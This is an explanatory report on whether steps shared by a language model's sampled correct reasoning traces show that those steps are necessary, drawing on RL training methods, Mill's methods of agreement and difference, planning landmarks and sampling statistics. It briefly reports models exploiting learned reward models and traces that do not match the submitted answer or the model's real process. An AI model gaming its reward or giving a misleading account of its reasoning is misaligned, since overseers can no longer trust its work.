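# Steps shared by sampled correct solutions as evidence of necessary reasoning

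## Reasoning traces, answer-only rewards and three meanings of a necessary step

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between reading a problem and giving its final answer. For a maths problem, it resembles a student's working, with a restatement of the question, some calculations, perhaps a false start, and a conclusion. A model given the same problem ten times will usually write ten different traces, and several of them may reach the right answer. Some recent training methods compare these successful traces, identify the steps that most of them share, and reward the model for including those steps in later attempts. These methods assume that a step that recurs in correct solutions is needed to reach the answer.

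The assumption is attractive partly because nobody has to write out a model solution or mark the working line by line. It is also easy to doubt, since ten students from one class may all draw the same diagram out of habit. Judging it requires some background on how models produce traces, what the usual training reward leaves out, and what "needs" could mean.

### How a model samples a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and everything written so far. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The same process looks simpler at the level of steps, where a step is one unit of the trace, such as a sentence, a calculation or an inference. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought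 Reasoning* (2025) treats it as a product of conditional probabilities. For a question $q$, steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and a final answer $a$:

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n,a\mid q)=\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},q)\right]P(a\mid s_1,\dots,s_n,q)$$

Each factor depends on all the earlier steps, so repeated samples diverge. If one attempt starts by converting a number to decimal and another starts by counting its digits, their later steps build on different text. The temperature setting controls how much the samples vary. Near zero, sampling almost always picks the most likely token, so the attempts look alike. At 1, sampling follows the model's own probabilities.

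A rollout is one sampled attempt, started either from the prompt or from a chosen point inside an existing trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is a poor basis for claims about how a model reasons, because it is only one draw from the model's distribution over possible traces. Traces that a model produces from the same prompt can differ in correctness as well as wording. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied which sentences in a trace matter, using ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

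### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning turns this variation into a training signal. The model makes several attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and an update makes the text of the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For problems with a known answer, the reward that is easiest to compute depends only on the final answer. A program extracts that answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes. Researchers call training with such a check reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. From here on, a correct trace means one whose final answer passes such a check, whether or not its steps are sound.

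*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from an earlier report, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each attempt gets an "advantage", a measure of how much better it did than its siblings:

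$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, six right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

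With an answer-only reward, every token in an attempt carries the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a trace that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as the sound inference beside it. If all eight attempts are right, every reward equals the mean, and the signal does not favour the better-argued ones.

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometry problem to illustrate the trouble. A diagram shows a telescopic door made of small rhombuses, each with sides of 0.4 units and an internal angle of 60°. The fully extended door is 8.0 units wide. The question asks for $n$, which both traces treat as the number of rhombuses. In one trace, the 60° angle makes the base of each rhombus equal to its side, so $8.0 = 0.4n$ and $n$ is 20. The other trace also divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20, but then halves the result to 10, on the ground that each rhombus has two sides,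 and adds 1 for a "starting point" to reach 11. It then changes the answer back to 20 "upon revising the structure", without giving a reason.

Both traces end at 20, so both earn the same reward. If they are in the same GRPO group, they also have the same advantage, and the update encourages the halving and the unexplained jump back to 20 along with the other steps. But the division appears in both traces, while the halving and the added 1 appear in only one. Keeping only the shared steps would therefore retain the good step and drop the bad ones. The AutoRubric method uses roughly this approach to build the list of checkpoints it uses to score later traces.

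One badly argued trace proves little about training in general, but Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured how often traces and answers disagree in *Prioritizing the Best*. They used an answer-only reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, then tested it on five benchmarks. They calculated accuracy first by counting all right answers, then by excluding those where the trace supported a different conclusion from the submitted answer. (In one example, the trace derives −11 but the model submits 10, the expected answer.) Ordinary accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, while the stricter measure rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%, so almost all of the net gain was in right answers whose traces supported a different conclusion.

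A judge model (a language model used for marking) classified which traces agreed with their answers, so some of the gap could be marking error. Marking error probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because a hand check of 100 verdicts from a judge doing the same job in the AutoRubric experiments found precision above 90% and recall above 85%. The bigger limitation is that a trace can pass the agreement test even if its reasoning is bad throughout, as long as that reasoning leads to the submitted answer.

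*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the rewarded answer when a question has only a few options, and even more likely when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

Training can also reward the steps directly. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step, and reports better results with it than with a single score at the end. The R1 team nevertheless avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. They also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit the model. Human labels can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a well-known set of carefully annotated solution steps has roughly 20% of its labels wrong. A signal about steps that needs neither human labels nor a stronger model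 would therefore be useful, and the model's own correct traces may provide one.

### From agreement on answers to agreement on steps

The idea of trusting what many samples have in common goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method, self-consistency, samples many traces for one question, reads off the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and returns the most common:

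$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

The method uses each trace only to reach an answer, then discards it and votes on the answers alone. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the gain arises because incorrect lines of reasoning tend to lead to different answers, whereas correct ones, however different from one another, lead to the same answer. Later work has found limits to this hypothesis. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce the error, and that for small models this happens on most hard science problems. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that the gains level off early on more recent models. *Reasoning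 Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that wrong answers are rarer but more concentrated in models trained to reason at length, and a vote cannot correct concentrated errors.

Two newer lines of work apply the idea to steps rather than answers. In the AutoRubric paper, Jia and colleagues compare their method to sampling many attempts and looking for convergence. They keep only the traces with correct answers, and propose that a step found in many of them is "likely to represent a causally essential component of the reasoning process". In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine several sampled traces into one improved trace. Citing Wang and colleagues, they start from the observation that flawed steps tend to appear in only one sample, while correct steps recur.

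The citation offers little support here. The 2022 hypothesis was about final answers, and Wang and colleagues expected the reasoning behind them to vary. They argued for the vote on the grounds that a complex problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, and that agreement between different routes is more convincing than one route repeated. In that case, a problem with many good routes might have few steps common to all of them. If every sampled trace does contain the same step, the samples may all have taken the same route.

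Ling and colleagues need recurring steps to be correct, whereas Jia and colleagues need them to be essential. The second claim is much stronger, because a correct step can appear in every solution without any of them depending on it, such as restating the question or checking the arithmetic at the end.

Neither claim follows from recurrence alone. Recurrence here means the share of sampled correct traces that contain a given step. In the door example, which has only two traces, the division has a recurrence of 100% and the halving 50%.

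### Three meanings of "necessary"

"Essential" and "necessary" can each mean at least three things, and a step can be necessary in one sense but not the others.

A step is *logically necessary* if every valid solution to the problem includes it. For example, any valid solution to the question of which of 91 and 97 are prime has to establish that 91 is not prime. Dividing 91 by 7 establishes this, but so does dividing by 13, so dividing by 7 is optional even if a thousand sampled traces all do it. Logical necessity depends only on the problem, not on any model, so a claim of it has to rest on an argument about every valid solution, including those that no model has written.

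A step is *necessary for the model* on a particular problem if that model is less likely to answer correctly when something keeps it from using the step. An example from Bogdan and colleagues shows how much this can differ from logical necessity. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with a shortcut, five digits at four bits each, which leads towards the wrong answer, 20. In the thirteenth sentence it switches to converting the number to decimal, which gives 419,430, a number that takes 19 bits. The researchers resampled the rest of the trace many times, both with that sentence and with sentences of different meaning in its place. The share of correct answers was much higher with the original sentence.

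The conversion therefore mattered a great deal to this model at this point, but it is not logically necessary. The leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is three bits rather than four, so the shortcut gives 19 once the leading zero is left out. The model's own trace gives this explanation about fifty sentences later. A model that left out the zero from the start might do just as well without the conversion, so any claim that a step is necessary in this sense has to name the model.

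*Necessity in the written trace* is narrower still. A step in a particular trace is necessary in this sense if deleting it changes the answer the model gives from the remaining text. For example, a short trace for the same problem might consist of two sentences, "Five digits at four bits each make 20" and "The first digit has a leading zero, so subtract one." Without the second sentence, a model that had to answer immediately would quite likely answer 20. If so, the second sentence is necessary in that trace, even though a trace that converts the number to decimal doesn't need it.

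Repetition can hide this kind of necessity. If a trace makes the point about the leading zero twice, deleting either sentence may not change the result, though deleting both would. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) give this warning about scores based on removing one step at a time in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, and add that deleting written steps does not reveal the model's internal computation. Some direct evidence supports distinguishing the text from the computation. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) found that on artificial look-up puzzles, rewriting a stated step switched a small model's answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases, while altering the model's internal representation of the same step did so in 76.9%.

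It also matters whether the model is allowed to keep writing after the deletion, because it can then put the missing step back. A step that tends to return in this way is overdetermined, so removing it once is weak evidence about whether the model could do without it.

The rest of this report states which of the three senses applies wherever a step is called necessary. Recurrence is distinct from all three because it is measured by counting what a model happened to write. Showing logical necessity requires an argument about all valid solutions, and showing the other two requires an intervention on the model's attempts or on the text.

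## Why a step found in every correct solution may still be avoidable

In AutoRubric, Jia and colleagues assume that a step found in many correct traces is probably "causally essential" and that a step appearing only now and then is "more likely to be spurious or unnecessary". A diagram in their paper shows four traces that reach the right answer. Some lettered steps, including the calculation of the final answer, recur across the traces and become checkpoints. The method drops step e because it is infrequent.

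Jia and colleagues hedge both claims and call the idea an intuition. Their experiments measure how well a model does after training on the resulting checkpoints, but don't test whether it can still reach the answer when a step is blocked. Better results after training would not show that a step is necessary, because it can be a useful hint without being essential.

### One sum, four routes

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* illustrates redundant and missing steps with the mental calculation of 99² + 99 + 1, which equals 9901. The problem is also a good test of shared steps because it is short enough that several solutions can be compared side by side.

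| Working | Writes 9801? | Writes 9900? |
|---|---|---|
| 99² = 9801, then 9801 + 99 = 9900, then 9900 + 1 = 9901 | yes | yes |
| 99² + 99 = 99 × 100 = 9900, then 9900 + 1 = 9901 | no | yes |
| 99² = 9801 and 99 + 1 = 100, then 9801 + 100 = 9901 | yes | no |
| 99² + 99 + 1 = 100² − 99, then 10,000 − 99 = 9901 | no | no |

(The last route works because 100² is 99² + 2 × 99 + 1, which is 99 too many.)

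Suppose a model produces eight correct traces for 99 × 99 + 99 + 1, of which five add from left to right and three multiply 99 by 100. All eight reach 9900, so that step has a recurrence of 100% and, by the first claim, is probably essential. But a solver can avoid 9900 by adding 99 and 1 first, then computing 9801 + 100 = 9901. If the eight traces had instead been a mixture of this route and left-to-right addition, 9801 would have looked essential and 9900 would not, even though the problem is the same.

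Every solution that combines the first two terms, 99² + 99, before dealing with the 1 reaches 9900. The number turns up so often because that order of addition is a common preference, but the problem doesn't require it.

### Two different probabilities

Write $S$ for the event that a trace contains a given step, and $C$ for the event that its final answer is correct. Counting steps in correct traces estimates

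$$P(S\mid C),$$

the chance that a correct trace contains the step. Whether the step is necessary for the model depends on a different quantity,

$$P(C\mid \mathrm{do}(\lnot S)),$$

the chance of a correct answer when something prevents the model from using the step. The "do" notation, which *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* takes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that somebody has intervened to keep the step out. A trace that merely happens to lack the step does not count.

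Suppose two models each attempt the sum 100 times, and each gets 80 right, always by way of 9900. Recurrence is 100% for both. The sampling software is then set to reject any continuation that reaches 9900 and draw another. One model adds 99 and 1 first and still gets 80 right. The other fails to find a new route and gets 10 right. Preventing the step leaves the first model's accuracy unchanged but lowers the second's by 70 percentage points, and nothing in the original traces indicated this difference.

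Recurrence does put a ceiling on the cost. Assume that the intervention changes only those attempts that would have used the step. The correct attempts that never used it then stay correct, and they make up a share $1-P(S\mid C)$ of all correct attempts. It follows that

$$P(C)-P(C\mid \mathrm{do}(\lnot S))\;\le\; P(S\mid C)\,P(C).$$

If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and a step recurs in 5% of its correct solutions, blocking that step can lower its accuracy by at most 4 points. If the step recurs in all of them, blocking it could lower accuracy by as much as 80 points or not at all. So a low recurrence can show that the model's overall accuracy on a problem hardly depends on a step, but a high recurrence doesn't show whether it does.

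If every correct attempt contains a step, then every attempt without it failed, but the missing step may not have caused those failures. A model that misreads the sum as 9² + 9 + 1 will answer 91 and never write 9900. The misreading explains both the missing step and the wrong answer. Testing whether the step is necessary requires a different experiment, in which a model reads the sum correctly but is kept from writing 9900. That model may well still answer correctly.

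*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* makes a similar objection to methods that identify important steps by correlational measures such as attention weights or likelihood scores. These methods can associate frequent or prominent steps with correctness without checking whether the steps affect the answer.

### Mill's Method of Agreement

The inference from shared steps to essential ones is much older than language models. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described what he called the Method of Agreement. An investigator collects several cases of an effect and looks for earlier circumstances they share. If they share only one, it is probably the cause. In Mill's notation, circumstances A, B and C come before the effect *a* in one case, and A, D and E in another. Only A is present both times, so A looks like the cause of *a*.

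Mill thought this method had a "characteristic imperfection" because it depends on *a* having had the same cause on both occasions. C might have produced it in the first case and E in the second, with A contributing nothing. He called this possibility the plurality of causes. An effect can have a certain cause and "yet be perfectly capable of being produced without it". In one of his examples, the upbringings of two great artists turn out to share a single circumstance. It doesn't follow that the circumstance made them great, since many different causes can produce the same type of character.

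Mill's two cases have only A in common, but traces that one model writes for one problem share many features, including the restated question, the layout and the last line. Agreement alone therefore gives no reason to single out 9900 from the rest.

On Mill's account, more cases help only if they vary. If A keeps preceding *a* while everything else changes, then either A is the cause or there are as many causes as cases, and the second possibility becomes harder to believe as the number of cases grows. Repeating the same kind of case only helps catch mistakes of observation. A single case that lacks a circumstance shared by all the others is worth more to Mill than any number of repetitions. By this standard, one sound trace that computes 9801 + 100 shows that 9900 is logically avoidable, even if a thousand more traces go through 9900.

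Counting steps can validly show that a step is not logically necessary, because one sound solution without the step is enough to prove this. AutoRubric instead uses counts to infer that steps are necessary. If a step appears in six of eight correct traces, the other two show that it is avoidable, provided that they are sound and did not rely on the step without writing it down. A rule that accepts any step found in "many" correct traces will therefore accept some steps that the same sample shows to be optional.

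Mill thought that agreement among cases, however many and varied, could never show whether a factor A causes an outcome *a* or both are effects of something else. He used the Method of Difference to decide, comparing a case that contains A, B and C with one that contains only B and C. If *a* disappears along with A, then A was the cause or an indispensable part of it. Blocking a step and resampling the rest of a trace is an experiment of this kind.

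Mill limited the result to the case at hand, because the same effect may have another cause elsewhere. If a model cannot do the sum without 9900, that shows a limit of the model, since the sum can be done without it.

### Landmarks in automated planning

In automated planning, a branch of computer science, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point during every valid plan, so no solution can avoid it. If a robot arm has to lift block C, and block D sits on top of it, then "C is clear" is a landmark, because the arm cannot pick up C until D is out of the way.

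"Every valid plan" includes the plans that nobody has found. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all valid plans for a task, $\Pi'$ a sample of them, and $F(\pi)$ the set of facts that are true at some point during plan $\pi$. The landmarks are the facts common to all of $\Pi$, and

$$\bigcap_{\pi\in\Pi}F(\pi)\;\subseteq\;\bigcap_{\pi\in\Pi'}F(\pi).$$

A landmark is a fact that holds at some point in every valid plan, so the sampled plans share every landmark, but they may share other facts too. Sampling more plans can only reduce the number of these extra facts. With a sample of one, every fact in the plan counts as shared. If traces behaved like valid plans, the steps common to all the sampled traces would include every logically necessary step, along with an unknown number of avoidable ones.

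Hoffmann and colleagues' method also produced false candidates, although these came from a shortcut in the search and not from sampling. In one example, a traveller has to get from city A to city D, either through E or by a longer road through B and C. The program works backwards from the goal and considers only the earliest actions that could achieve it. The road through E is shorter, so the program proposes "at E" as a landmark. It then removes every action that leads to E and checks whether D can still be reached. The traveller can still reach D through B and C, so the program discards E.

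This test is the planning counterpart of preventing a step, and it can consider every route because the task description lists every permitted action. It is only approximate, because it treats actions as never undoing a fact, which makes goals easier to reach. If the goal is still out of reach, the candidate is certainly a landmark, but the test misses some landmarks. An exact answer can take far more computation. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A maths problem in ordinary English usually comes without a list of permitted moves, so a program has no complete set of routes to check.

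The facts of the starting situation and the goal are trivial landmarks, because they are true in every valid plan by definition. Likewise, every correct trace for the sum ends in 9901, so a checkpoint for 9901 adds nothing to a reward that already checks the answer.

Recent planning research has also deliberately moved from looking for landmarks shared by every possible plan to looking for those shared by every plan in a sample. Landmarks that a program derives from one task description are tied to that task's objects. *Revisiting Landmarks* (Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns landmarks from a few solved examples, with the aim of carrying them over to new tasks of the same type. The algorithm repeatedly looks for the next state that fits a common description in all the training plans. For truck deliveries, the handwritten landmarks used as a model are reaching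 a package, picking it up, reaching its destination and dropping it. The learned landmarks helped a planner solve some larger problems.

The algorithm looks only at the training plans, so it cannot rule out that some other plan skips a learned landmark. That matters less if the landmark serves only as guidance. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise keep some unproved orderings between landmarks, because their program uses these to guide the planner without enforcing them, and a route without detours is often good guidance. A training reward puts more pressure on a model, because a trace that takes another route scores lower even if the route is sound.

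### Rare steps that matter

The claim about sporadic steps is partly right. Suppose one correct trace in twenty takes the last route in the table and rewrites the sum as 100² − 99. By the ceiling worked out above, a model that is right 80% of the time would lose at most 4 percentage points of accuracy without this step. The other routes show that the step is also logically avoidable, so it is unnecessary in both senses.

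The rewriting isn't "spurious", because it is correct and the solution needs it to connect 10,000 − 99 to the question. A model might still answer 9901 if someone deleted the rewriting and left the subtraction, so the step may not be necessary in the written trace, but the argument would still have a gap without it. A filter that uses only recurrence cannot distinguish a sound but uncommon step like this one from an uncommon mistake, so it removes both.

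The harm this does depends on the problem. If nearly all correct traces follow one route, most of the rare steps will be slips and digressions, and dropping them loses little. But if a problem has ten equally common routes, each with its own key step, then each key step appears in only 10% of correct traces, and the filter drops all ten. It keeps only what the routes share, which may be no more than the restated question and the answer.

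Planning researchers handle such cases with disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts where at least one must be true at some point in every plan. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planning system that uses them. Hanou and colleagues give the example of a truck that can pass through either of two grid cells on its way to a delivery. Passing through one cell or the other is a landmark, although neither cell is a landmark by itself. Mill had noticed the same pattern among causes, where no single circumstance is present every time but "one or other of several always is".

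The first three routes in the table fit this pattern, since each contains 9801 or 9900. A checkpoint that accepted either number would be fairer than one that required 9900, but it would still fail the fourth route, which contains neither. A disjunction drawn from a sample has the same weakness as a single shared step, because the next trace may contain none of its alternatives.

### What the inference assumes

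For recurrence to be good evidence that a step is necessary, at least four assumptions have to hold.

1. The traces are sound. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that traces with the right answer often contain wrong or needless steps. Their instructions to the model that compares traces tell it to leave out an incorrect calculation even if several traces contain it. Unsound traces distort the count in both directions. A mistake common to all of them gets a recurrence of 100%, and a lucky guess that skips a logically necessary step makes that step look optional.

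2. The matching is reliable. Somebody, or some program, has to decide when two traces contain the same step. "Reaches 9900" describes both the left-to-right addition and the multiplication by 100, while "adds 99 to 9801" describes only the addition. The looser the description, the more universal the step appears. A trace can also use a step silently, as when a model goes from 9801 + 99 + 1 directly to 9901.

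3. The written step contributes to the answer. A model that has reached the answer in some other way may write the step afterwards as an explanation. Step and answer are then two effects of one cause, which is the possibility that Mill said agreement could not exclude, and they will keep appearing together in any number of samples. Jia and colleagues themselves cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its answer.

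4. The samples are varied and independent. Ten traces that follow the same habit are, for Mill's purposes, close to one case repeated ten times, and a small sample can easily miss an uncommon route.

Variety is the most demanding of these. To support a claim about what a model needs, the sample must also include the routes the model would use if its usual ones were blocked, and ordinary sampling may never produce those. In the example of the two models, the one that switched to 9801 + 100 when 9900 was blocked had not used that route in any of its 80 correct attempts.

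## Sampling correct solutions: number, independence and variety of methods

Jia and colleagues collect AutoRubric's traces before the main training. They first train their base model with ordinary answer-only reinforcement learning for one pass through the training problems, so that it gets more of them right. The trained model then writes eight traces per problem. If more than three reach the right answer, a larger language model compares the correct traces and writes the checkpoints. Otherwise, the problem gets no checkpoints.

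The procedure produced checkpoints for 26,144 of 38,870 training problems (67.26%). It needs at least four correct solutions out of eight attempts, so the hardest problems tend to be among the 12,726 left over. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 99% chance of getting at least four right, compared with 64% at a success rate of 50% and 6% at 20%. The method therefore mostly gives no guidance about steps on the problems where the model struggles most, and where it does give guidance, the evidence consists of four to eight correct traces.

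### What a handful of traces can show

Suppose that all $n$ correct traces for a problem contain a certain step. Let $q$ be the share of the model's correct traces that would lack the step in the long run. If the traces are independent, the chance that all $n$ contain it is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

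With four traces the bound is 53%, so a step that appears in every one of them could still be missing from half of the model's correct traces. The bound falls to 31% with eight traces and 6% with 50, and reaching 1% takes 299 correct traces.

Even then, the bound limits only how often the model leaves the step out, not how well it would do without it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) shows that these can differ widely. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, valid solutions include 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution to such a puzzle, so Zhou and Li could also see which routes a model never took.

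Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". In 28 cases, an early version of a 3-billion-parameter model had used an opening that a later version, after more reinforcement learning, never used in 320 attempts. By the formula above, the later version probably uses such an opening less than 1% of the time. But when Zhou and Li supplied the opening, the later version completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time.

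These 28 openings were a favourable selection because the early version had already succeeded with them. Over a broader set, the later version still did much better with an opening, completing a solution in 21.2% of attempts compared with 1.8% without one. Ordinary sampling would not have revealed this difference, however many samples were drawn.

### Eight draws from one model

The sampling software draws each trace separately, so eight traces from the same model and prompt are independent draws, but they all share that model's bias toward certain methods. If a model takes one route in 90% of its correct traces, four correct traces will all take that route 66% of the time, and eight will do so 43% of the time. In those cases, every step that the route requires has a recurrence of 100%.

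Models habitually favour certain methods. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions by people and by models and reports the widest gap in geometry, where people favour added lines, symmetry and relations between angles, while models tend to introduce coordinates and solve equations. A step such as "place the triangle's corner at the origin" could therefore recur in every trace for a problem that a person would solve by drawing one extra line.

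Eight traces count as eight pieces of evidence for estimating what share of this model's correct traces, under this prompt, contain a step, but as fewer for estimating that share across models and wordings of the problem. Eight members of one household in an opinion survey likewise provide less evidence about the population than eight people chosen independently. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to work by Leslie Kish in 1965.

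*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the correction for repeated samples from a language model. The derivation concerns correct answers, but it works for any yes-or-no property of a trace, such as containing a step. Let each of $n$ traces contain the step with probability $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two traces. The number of traces $K$ that contain the step then has variance

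$$\mathrm{Var}(K)=ns(1-s)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The factor in square brackets is the extra variance due to correlation. Dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent traces that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For eight traces with a correlation of 0.3, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. More sampling helps little, because $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 3.3. Putting 2.6 into the earlier formula raises the upper bound from 31% to roughly 69%. (This is only a rough guide, since the effective size comes from a variance and the bound comes from the chance of a unanimous sample.)

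The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and measured correlations on other tasks are higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A rating leaves much less room for variation than a page of reasoning, so correlations for steps may well be lower. Using different models doesn't remove the problem. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models' outputs on a classification task had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

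### How reinforcement learning narrows the range of routes

AutoRubric's traces come from a model that has just finished an epoch of reinforcement learning, and there is good evidence that such training can make a model's solutions more alike.

The reward itself doesn't favour one correct route over another. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, point out that the usual training objective penalises drift from the original model, and that its ideal solution keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged. They attribute the loss of routes to small samples. If one of two equally good routes happens to appear more often in a batch, the update makes it more likely, so it tends to appear more often in the next batch too.

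One test of this used a toy model with 300 possible responses, of which two groups were correct. Even when the groups started out equally likely, their probabilities diverged, generally more with smaller batches. In 92.4% of 900 runs, some of which began with unequal groups, one group fell below an average of one sample per batch within 1,000 updates. Only 2.6% of those groups rose back above that level in the next 200 updates, since a route that no longer appears in the samples can't earn any reward.

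Real models show the same narrowing. In the Countdown experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5% between training steps 50 and 275. Over the same period, the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The share also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, so puzzles that it no longer solved at all could explain at most part of the overall fall.

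Over the first 50 steps, the share instead rose from 9.7% to 33.7%, because the untrained model had rarely produced a valid answer in the required format. A short warm-up like AutoRubric's could therefore have widened or narrowed the range of routes.

Ordinary maths problems have no complete list of solutions, so researchers use a judge model to sort correct solutions by approach. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, did this for problems they had screened to have at least three workable approaches. Sixteen correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model contained 2.30 approaches on average before GRPO training and 1.79 after it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The judge matched human labels on 85% of pairs of solutions, and human annotators agreed with each other on 80%, so the smaller drop is not very reliable.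 The low starting point may matter more here, because even before training, sixteen correct solutions typically missed an approach that was known to work.

*DyJR* (2026) found a much steeper fall in variety for a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 problems. Before GRPO, the sixteen responses to each problem included at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, but only 12% after it. With the paper's own training method, which is designed to preserve variety, the figure was 58%. These counts include strategies from wrong attempts, so they may overstate how varied the correct traces were.

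Zhou and Li give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he intended, drops 5, and has 110 left. A solver can find last year's number by working backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 / 2 = 50) or by calling it $x$ and solving $(2x+15)-5=110$. A 7-billion-parameter model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct traces. After reinforcement learning, it did so in none of 64 attempts and used the equation in 53. Working backwards is still valid, but comparing the trained model's traces would not reveal it.

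Training doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's solutions. OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on worked examples, then on comparisons between better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. Over these stages, its accuracy across six maths benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the variety of its first calculations hardly changed (entropy fell from 1.19 to 1.14). The final version still worked backwards on the cookie problem in 6 of 64 attempts. Zhou and Li also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several worked solutions per Countdown puzzle. It found 70.9% of the valid solutions, compared with 26.8% for a similar model after GRPO, but was less accurate on a single attempt (33.3% compared with 42.9%).

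### Ways to find other routes

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied traces. It makes unlikely tokens more likely everywhere in a trace, so it produces new wording and new mistakes as well as new methods. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that the best temperature for solving a question within a fixed number of attempts depends on the question's difficulty, and is close to zero for some easy questions.

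Zhou and Li compared several remedies on their late, narrowed Countdown model, with 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

| Change to the sampling | Share of valid solutions found | Accuracy on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 0.7) | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Ask for a different method | 12.5% | 28.2% |
| Raise the temperature to 1.0 | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Blend some layers with those of the early version | 15.2% | 30.5% |
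| Take half of the attempts from the early version | 21.1% | 16.1% |

The prompt and temperature each added less than two percentage points. Using the early version helped more, presumably because it still had the openings that later training suppressed, but many of its attempts were wrong.

Changing how the problem is presented may broaden the range of sampled solutions more than raising the temperature does. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that, on a symbolic task, randomising the presentation broadened three models' solutions by 27 to 34 percentage points more than a higher temperature did. Randomising also beat Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks the model for five responses with a probability for each, by 23 to 25 points.

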